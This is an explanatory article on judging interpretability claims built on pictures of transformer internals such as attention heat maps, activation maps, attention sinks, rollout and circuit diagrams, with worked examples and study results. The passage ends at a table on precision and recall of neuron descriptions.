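# Evaluating interpretability claims that rest on pictures of a neural network's pathways and specialised components

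## Pictures of a network's insides and the claims made from them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters automatically, so reading the program code does not reveal why a network gave a particular answer. Researchers can record the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, but there are far too many to read as a list, so they usually publish pictures such as heat maps, bar charts, galleries of examples, and diagrams of boxes and arrows.

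Authors tend to make one of two claims based on such pictures. One is that a component, meaning any part of the network that researchers can single out and change, specialises in a task. The other is that information travels by a particular route, say from an early word of the input, through certain components, to the answer. Both claims can be true, and researchers often first suspect them after seeing a picture. But each picture shows only the specific thing it plots, and the claim usually goes well beyond that.

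### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Much interpretability research follows the description of how transformers work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

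The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, which a series of layers then updates. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work side by side and move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head compares a "query" vector $q_i$ with a "key" vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ that it may draw on (in a model that writes from left to right, these are position $i$ and the ones before it). It turns the results into proportions that add up to one, the attention weights:

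$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax is the standard function for converting scores into proportions. The head also computes a "value" vector $v_j$ at each position, mixes these vectors in the proportions $A_{ij}$, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that this procedure has two separable parts, with the attention weights determining which positions the head reads from and other matrices determining what it reads there and in what form it passes that on.

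The second part of a layer is the feed-forward layer, which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. That result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the number or vector that any other component produces on a given input. Some models replace the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

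*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses prompts that consist of four words, a full stop, and the first three words again. The model must supply the fourth. After "river lamp stone cloud . river lamp stone", the right continuation is "cloud". Huang drew the words at random from a pool of common English words, so general knowledge of English helps little and the model has to get the answer from the prompt. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, gets 99.5% of these prompts right. It is old and very small by current standards, but researchers still use it because they can test all 144 heads one at a time.

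A well-known hypothesis is that transformers do this with induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends strongly to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. In the example, an induction head at the last "stone" would attend to the position of "cloud". This works because a head in an earlier layer writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "cloud" contains information about "stone". Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in two-layer models with attention heads and no feed-forward layers, so in a larger model it remains a hypothesis to test.

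### Five kinds of picture

The attention heat map is the oldest of the five kinds of picture in common use for transformers. It is a grid of tokens against tokens, or a set of lines between words, in which the shade of a cell or the thickness of a line shows the attention weight $A_{ij}$ of one head on one input. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented a tool for drawing these maps and noted that BERT-Large, a language model of the time, produces 384 different attention patterns for each input. Anyone who prints a single map has therefore chosen it from many. The map also omits the value vectors. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, acknowledge that their account of attention covers the weighting between pairs of tokens but not the specific information that flows between them.

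An activation map shades each word of a text, or each region of an image, by a single component's activation. Researchers also run a large collection of inputs through the network and list the few on which the component's activation was highest. This list of top examples shows only the extreme end of the component's range.

Expert-usage charts count the tokens sent to each expert. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues published a typical one in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) for Mixtral, whose router sends each token to two of eight experts in every layer. The chart shows each expert's share of tokens from biology abstracts, philosophy papers, computer code and other sorts of text, with a line at one-eighth to mark an even spread. They had wondered whether experts would divide the work by subject but saw no obvious pattern, and only a set of synthetic mathematics problems stood out slightly. *RouterInterp*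 (2026) found similar evidence in newer models, where the features that predict routing to a single expert fall, on average, into about eleven separate clusters of meaning.

All of these pictures come from watching an unaltered network run, but a circuit diagram does not. Its boxes are components, its arrows are connections that carry one component's output to another, and together they show the part of the network that researchers claim is responsible for some behaviour. The standard example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which uses a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of the classes: "name-mover"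 heads are responsible for the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one. An arrow in such a diagram typically means that the researchers altered that connection, measured how much the output changed, and decided that the change was large enough to keep the arrow, so the diagram as a whole does not show any single measured number.

The attribution graph looks similar but covers only one prompt. Its nodes are features, which are directions in activation space that researchers interpret as single concepts. These features belong to a more readable substitute network that imitates parts of the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the number on an arrow as the direct contribution of one feature to the input of another. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by its effect per unit on the second, through the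 residual stream and the attention heads, with the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. The number is therefore exact for the substitute, but how well it describes the original depends on how well the substitute imitates it.

### From the picture to the claim

Suppose a researcher draws the heat map of one head of GPT-2 small on the "river lamp stone cloud" prompt, and the row for the last "stone" is pale except for one dark cell under "cloud". Most readers will conclude that this head specialises in copying and that the word "cloud" travels from the fourth position, through this head, to the answer.

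The dark cell represents a single number, the share of the head's attention that went to that position. The map covers one prompt, but a claim of specialisation also concerns what the head does on other inputs, including those that call for no copying. The claim about the route depends on three things the map does not show: that the head took the word's identity from that position (rather than something else, such as a trace of the preceding word, "stone"), that later layers used what the head wrote, and that the answer did not arrive mainly through another head.

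Careful authors often mark the gap between a picture and the claim made from it with a single word, which is easily lost when others repeat the claim. Vig shows a head in GPT-2 in which "She" strongly attends to "nurse" while "He" attends more to "doctor", and writes that the head "appears to" work out whom a pronoun refers to and that the model "may" encode gender bias.

Lists of top examples carry a similar risk. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) name three assumptions that such lists encourage: that the examples are representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. The first assumption can be false without any sign of it in the pictures. *Beyond Routing* (2026), a study of image models with experts, describes one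 expert whose top images in a standard collection made it look selective for deer. Tests on a second collection showed that it preferred a grainy, finely detailed texture, which the deer pictures also had.

Visualisation can still help researchers form hypotheses to test, as one researcher told Yeh and colleagues in an interview. The heat map of the copying prompt is good for about that much. Researchers can use it to choose one head among 144 for an experiment.

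### Plausible and faithful explanations

Readers easily accept the larger claim because the picture makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. On their account, a heat map is a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the decision, and that claim can be wrong.

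An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this plausible, but if the system did base its forecasts on such a belief, the explanation would be faithful, and the system's designers would badly need to know. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that a model may solve a task by a valid method that people find unintuitive, in which case the true account of it will look odd.

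An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to the model's reasoning is more dangerous than one that is faithful but unconvincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Checking whether explanations make their users more successful does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although every map was false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

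Pictures make interpretability claims harder to evaluate. Leavitt and Morcos write that a striking graphic can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it represents the phenomenon correctly. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable their results are and pay less attention to whether the results match the model, which rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful".

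Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to say how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They do not ask for perfect faithfulness, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

### A ladder of claims

How much evidence an explanation needs also depends on how much it asserts. Huang ranks claims about a component on five rungs, from correlation up to mechanistic role. For a head that might serve the copying task, they come to roughly this:

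| Rung | Evidence in the copying task | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's attention weight on the fourth word is high when the prompt has the repeated form | The pattern and the task occur together |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can name the fourth word from the head's output, on new prompts | The information is present there in a readable form |
| Intervention effect | Removing the head's contribution lowers the probability of the fourth word | The head makes a difference to the output, for this alteration and prompts like these |
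| Specific causal contribution | The removal harms copying more than other tasks of comparable difficulty | The head matters to copying in particular, beyond any general damage |
| Mechanistic role | An account of what the head reads, what it computes and what later parts do with the result predicts the effects of further changes | The head does this job in this way |

These claims are ordered by strength, and a researcher may well find an intervention effect without ever having trained a classifier. Claims about a pathway can be ordered in the same way, with a connection in place of the component.

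Attention maps, activation maps and usage charts are the weakest evidence. Decodability is stronger, but by less than it sounds. A classifier could easily read "cloud" from the residual stream at the fourth word, because the stream at that position starts out as the vector for "cloud". It would succeed just as well in a network that cannot copy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model's refusals of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier in the network may affect both the activations and the outcome.

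An intervention makes the claim causal, but the claim is still narrow. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues accept that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack. In the copying task, removing five heads of GPT-2 small had a clear effect, but the evidence that the effect was specific to copying did not hold up, so Huang places the finding on the third rung rather than the fourth. Huang thinks reaching the fifth would take different kinds of experiment.

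Joshi and colleagues instead use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention, and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened on one particular input if some activation had been different. Correlation and decodability both fall under association. Pearl's ladder has no separate rungs for specificity or mechanism, but unlike Huang's it covers single cases, which matters when the question is why a model gave one harmful answer. Huang's ladder is more useful for judging pictures of components, because going from "this head responds to copying" to "this is the copying head" crosses several of its rungs at once.

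The strength and kind of evidence for a claim can also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They graded their own evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models that also had feed-forward layers, and medium and correlational in large models.

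## Attention maps and where information comes from

A heat map such as the one of the copying head shows attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Because those vectors can differ in size, the token with the largest weight may not contribute most to the head's output.

### Weight and contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged the formula for a head's output so that every position has its own term:

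$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

An attention head reads the vector $x_j$ at position $j$, turns it into a value vector using $W^V$ and $b^V$, and applies the output matrix $W^O$ to get $f(x_j)$. Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the output at position $i$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. A heat map plots only $A_{ij}$. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed plotting the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead.

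The two plots can disagree about which token matters most. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of $f(x_j)$ in BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that fills in hidden words. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66. Suppose a head like this gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and that the transformed vectors are $(1, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 12)$ for the second. The output is

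$$0.9 \times (1, 0) + 0.1 \times (0, 12) = (0.9,\ 1.2)$$

The token with a tenth of the attention has contributed more than the token with nine-tenths of it.

Reversals this large are unusual. In an average BERT head, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically stay within about 22% of their mean, so for most words the weight is a fair guide to the contribution. The weight misleads most where it is systematically related to length. BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each passage, and earlier researchers were puzzled that this token received so much attention when changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the heads that attended most to the separator took almost no information from it. Over 992 Wikipedia extracts, the rank correlation between the separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was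 −0.69 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order, 0 no relation), compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

Length is not a complete measure either, since two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel.

### Attention sinks

The separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that carries little meaning but receives a large share of attention from many positions. In models that write from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, and it appears on a heat map as a dark stripe down the first column. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the name to Xiao and colleagues, who were trying to run models efficiently on long streams of text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The models' prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out, but keeping four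 of them in memory brought it back down.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces a head's weights to add up to one. A head that has nothing useful to add on some input must still put its attention somewhere, and if it attends to a token whose value vector is near zero, its output is near zero too. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced this by training a single head to output nothing for flagged tokens and to reproduce its input for all others. For the flagged tokens, the trained head attended to one shared token, whose value vector had shrunk almost to zero. The softmax constraint also explains why deleting the sink does so much damage, since the same total attention is then spread over tokens whose values are not small. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) notes that sinks disappear when researchers replace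 the softmax with a function that does not make the weights add up to one. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, add that training would favour sinks because they limit how far a deep model blends information from different tokens.

A head can put most of its attention on the sink for some kinds of text and be active on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in the 2023 language model Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. Setting its output to zero clearly worsened the model's predictions on code. Someone who had looked only at heat maps for encyclopedia articles would have concluded that the head does little.

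Some sinks do affect the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process images as well as text. In one group of these models, sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output, and removing their contribution left the output's direction almost unchanged (a cosine of at least 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). In Gemma-4, where the attention pattern looked the same, removing it changed the direction much more (a cosine of 0.02 to 0.67). *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that sink values tend to point against the values of other tokens, so that a sink partly cancels what the head takes from those tokens. The same dark stripe can therefore appear when a head is doing nothing, damping its own output, or producing output that depends heavily on the sink, and only the value vectors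 distinguish these cases.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions began with simpler networks. Most of them had a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors using learned weights, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often showed the weights as a heat map over the text and presented the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction.

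Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* from two premises. The first is that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. The second is that attending to quite different words should change the prediction; if it doesn't, the alternative weights explain the prediction as well as the originals do.

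Jain and Wallace tested the first premise with two standard measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared attention's ranking of the words with each measure's ranking using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. On IMDb film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at about 0.44 and with leave-one-out scores at 0.34. On messages about hockey and baseball, agreement was only 0.07 for one of the two classes. Agreement with gradients was much higher, between 0.50 and 0.79, when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processed each word separately.

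To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and they also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Both changes often made little difference. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction. Changing the weights did alter the output in some cases, notably for hospital notes of patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words determine the prediction in those notes.

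In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They deleted the vector with the highest weight, rescaled the rest, and compared the effect with that of deleting a random vector. Deleting the top vector nearly always had the larger effect, which supports the claim. However, in roughly 84% to 90% of cases, neither deletion changed the decision of their main type of model. They then deleted vectors in order of rank until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer deletions than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

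Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second premise. They pointed out that a trained part of the model computes the weights, and that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from it and chosen new ones separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation must be unique. An average IMDb review has 179 words, all feeding into a single number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result.

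They proposed four tests of their own. The first replaced the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the task needed attention. Two news datasets hardly needed it (on one of them the score fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so they dropped both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little for short film-review sentences but a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the adversarial weights found for those patients are less remarkable.

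In the third test, they gave the weights to a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should have been of no use to it. The fourth trained a complete adversarial model, with a loss that rewarded it for matching the original's predictions $\hat{y}$ while moving its attention $\alpha$ away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

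TVD and KL are standard measures of the difference between two distributions. The adversary is $a$, the original is $b$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. The results in the table are F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
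| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple classifier, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple classifier, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple classifier, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

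All four datasets had adversarial models that classified as well as the originals with substantially different attention, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by altering one text at a time. The original model's weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, but the adversary's weights were of little use to it except on anaemia.

Jain and Wallace thus established that a heat map from such a model cannot be *the* account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded this, writing that their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. Their reply established that the learned weights are not arbitrary and carry information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the weights are faithful, because a second classifier can benefit from knowing that "waste" is an informative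 word whether or not the first one relied on it. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, also weakened the first premise. It found that the methods often disagree with one another, so low agreement with any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

None of these numbers carry over directly to a modern language model, which has many attention heads in each of many layers, but one cause of the trouble does. A recurrent encoder spreads information across positions before the attention layer, so the vector at "waste" also contains information about the words around it. This would explain why attention did so much better in the models that processed words separately. Every transformer layer also mixes information across positions, so from the second layer on, a head that attends to a word's position receives a vector that already contains information from other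 positions.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this mixing with a method they called attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers to the original tokens. It treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. Since each layer also adds its result to what was already in the residual stream, rollout gives the old content and the new content half each. With $A^l$ as the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ as the identity matrix (every position attending only to itself), the calculation is

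$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^l = \hat{A}^l \hat{A}^{l-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

The entry of $R^l$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of token $j$ in the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$.

For example, a two-layer model might process a text of two tokens. Position 1 attends only to itself in both layers. In the first layer, position 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, which become 0.4 and 0.6 after the adjustment for the residual stream. In the second layer, it gives 0.1 to position 1 and 0.9 to itself, which become 0.05 and 0.95. The first token's share of the final vector at position 2 is then $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.43$. The second layer's heat map shows a weight of only 0.1 on position 1, which understates this share because most of the first token's information had already reached position 2 in the first layer.

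Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and recording how the prediction changed. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71. A variant that treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow through them reached 0.70. The advantage over raw attention nearly vanished when they used DistilBERT, a compact pretrained version of BERT, to classify sentiment. Raw attention, rollout and maximum flow all correlated with gradients at only about 0.1 in that test.

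Rollout rests on strong assumptions, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged. It assumes that information from different tokens combines in exact proportion to the attention weights, which ignores the value vectors. It gives old and new content equal weight, however much a layer adds. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, and it usually averages over heads, so a head that copies information counts no more than one that attends mostly to a sink. Because all its numbers are positive, a head that erases information looks the same as one that delivers it. In models that generate text from left to right, rollout is also biased towards the first tokens, because every later position can read them, and sinks make this bias worse. A rollout map is best read as a summary of where attention could have carried information.

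### One head on many texts

Rollout shows little about what a particular head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied this with a tool that examines a single head over a large and varied collection of text. Besides showing the usual maps, the tool breaks an attention score down into pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to, which helps explain why a cell in the map is dark. They applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model from 2024.

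One head behaved like an induction head that matches sounds instead of words. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair of features was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break following an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies the token that followed an earlier match.

Another head shows how a narrow set of examples can mislead. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified it as a "line width" head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track the number of characters in the current line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects the pieces of years and long words. When the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example, the head attends from the second piece to the first, and it likewise connects "interpret" and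 "ability". When they plotted the head's internal vectors along the directions of greatest variation, the line breaks, years and word pieces formed separate clusters. The old name was accurate only for the texts on which researchers had studied the head.

Even the account of the years was incomplete. The model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and both the attention maps and the feature pairs suggested that the head responded to all of them. But when Luger and colleagues put one year after another into a fixed prompt, strong attention stopped at 1986, a limit that none of the pictures had indicated.

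A broader sample of text can also suggest that behaviours that look different are the same. Researchers had named a third head for its part in answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In every case that Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied something that earlier processing had marked as relevant, whether an answer, a sentiment label or a speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that this is a single general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they cannot describe it precisely enough to test.

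The last head was the hardest to interpret. It attended between places and people, often in ways that made no sense at first. For example, "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head picked out whatever did *not* belong. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", with one foreign city in each list. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own in 98% of the sentences. The head's matrices also support this interpretation. The vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream (a mean cosine of 0.17), but in opposing directions after the head has turned them into queries and keys (−0.47). The cosine with foreign cities is then close to zero.

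In one example that still looked like noise, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pairs included a feature for Zambia at the position of "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned before, and written Zambian content into the residual stream at "a". The later head was using that content rather than the word "a" itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as their account predicts for a country that belongs in the text.

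The account is only partial. With the other 51 African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median attention was 0.27. This is well above 0.08 but well below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast mattered beyond its not being Zambia. Many of the head's other examples do not clearly fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues describe the pattern as part of what the head does with places. The experiments on cities, countries and years also changed the input and measured the attention, so they are good evidence about what drives the attention weights. They did not measure whether the model's output depended on the head.

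The Zambian "a" is the most useful of these cases for reading a heat map. A column's label names the token that the model received at that position, but by the middle layers, the content stored there may have come from somewhere else.

### Attention compared with intervention

Two studies from 2026 checked attention patterns against ablation, which removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The regression version has 18 layers, each with three heads for comparing the columns of a table. They measured how focused each head was by the entropy of its attention weights, scaled so that 0 means all the attention is on one item and 1 means it is evenly spread.

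Gupta and colleagues' simpler dataset had three input columns, and the model had to predict $a \times b + c$. In the first layer, Heads 0 and 2 were equally focused, both with an entropy of 0.22. Ablating Head 2 in that layer shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either of the other heads in any layer, while ablating Head 0 did almost nothing. On a second dataset with 50 columns, the two heads were again about equally focused in the first layer (0.22 and 0.24), and again only Head 2 had a large effect. Two artificial datasets are not much to generalise from, as Gupta and colleagues stress, but a single clear case is enough to refute the assumption that a sharply focused head must be important.

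The other study concerns a practice with more at stake. Biologists have trained transformers on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words, and some read attention between two genes as evidence that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this reading on two such models, scGPT and Geneformer. The main test used laboratory experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. If attention reflects regulation, a suppressed gene should have stronger attention links to the genes that changed than to those that did not. Kendiukhov scored this by the probability that a randomly chosen changed gene has a stronger link than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

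In a line of leukaemia cells, Geneformer's attention scored 0.704 for 280 suppressed genes, and the plain correlation between the genes' activity levels scored 0.703. The cell-to-cell variation in each candidate gene's activity scored 0.881, although it uses no information about the suppressed gene. Combining three such properties of single genes gave 0.895, and adding attention to them changed the result by −0.0004. In a line of retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation, at 0.748 to 0.658, but it again added almost nothing to the single-gene properties. Without that last comparison, the retinal result would have looked like good evidence that attention captures regulation.

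Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links and ablated the best matches. Removing the top 50 lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, which is within the range of chance. Removing 20 heads at random lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The ablations did change the model's internal vectors, so the null result is not due to a failed intervention.

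The study's title claims more than its supplementary analyses support. In those analyses, attention in the later layers does match known regulatory links, and 97% of this association remains after controlling for how similarly the two genes behave. Kendiukhov says more carefully that attention contains regulatory information, but that this information is redundant with simple properties of single genes for predicting the effect of suppressing a gene. There is also no established case of the procedure recovering known causal regulation at the scale of a whole genome, and Kendiukhov accepts that the negative results could in principle reflect a weakness of the test.

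## Activation maps and what a component responds to

Only attention heads have attention weights, so for neurons, experts and learned features, researchers usually plot activation instead. They tend to name the component after whatever makes it respond most strongly. Calling a component a "deer neuron" is a claim about which inputs go with high activation. This is correlation, the lowest rung of Huang's ladder, and the name can be wrong even as a description of that correlation.

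### The class-selectivity index

Selectivity is how much more strongly a component responds to one kind of input than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it in image classifiers with an index adapted from neuroscience. For each class of image, such as "deer" or "car", they averaged a unit's activation over all the test images in that class. (A unit is a single neuron or, in networks that scan an image with filters, one filter's whole map of responses.) The index compares the highest class average, $\mu_{max}$, with the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

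$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

It is 0 for a unit with the same average activation for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for one class only.

Suppose a unit's average activation is 4.0 for deer, 2.0 for horses, 1.0 for dogs, 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for cars. The average over the other four classes is 1.0, so the index for deer is $(4 - 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6$. If each class has the same number of pictures, deer account for only half of the unit's total activation (4.0 out of 8.0), even though most people would call this a deer unit.

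A unit with a low index can still carry a lot of information. A unit with an activation of 4 for five classes out of ten and 0 for the other five has an index of 0.38, even though its activation shows which group of five an image belongs to. The index also depends on which classes the researcher compares, just as the expert that preferred a grainy texture looked selective for deer in one collection of images.

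### What the strongest examples leave out

Galleries of top examples can also misrepresent what a component responds to. Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages of text through a language model, and a neuron is active on 1,000 of them. Baseball is the subject of 200, with activations between 6 and 10. Another 500 are about contract disputes and 300 are recipes, all with activations between 2 and 5. A gallery of the twenty strongest examples would show only baseball, although 800 of the 1,000 passages that activate the neuron are unrelated to it.

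We therefore need two measures to judge a description. Precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of passages activating the neuron that fit the description. Suppose the collection has 250 passages about baseball, 5,000 about any sport (including baseball), and 1,250 about baseball, contract disputes or recipes. Suppose also that baseball is the only sport that activates the neuron.

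| Description | Fit among the top 20 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 20 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Sport | 20 | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Baseball, contract disputes or recipes | 20 | 1,000 of 1,250 (80%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |

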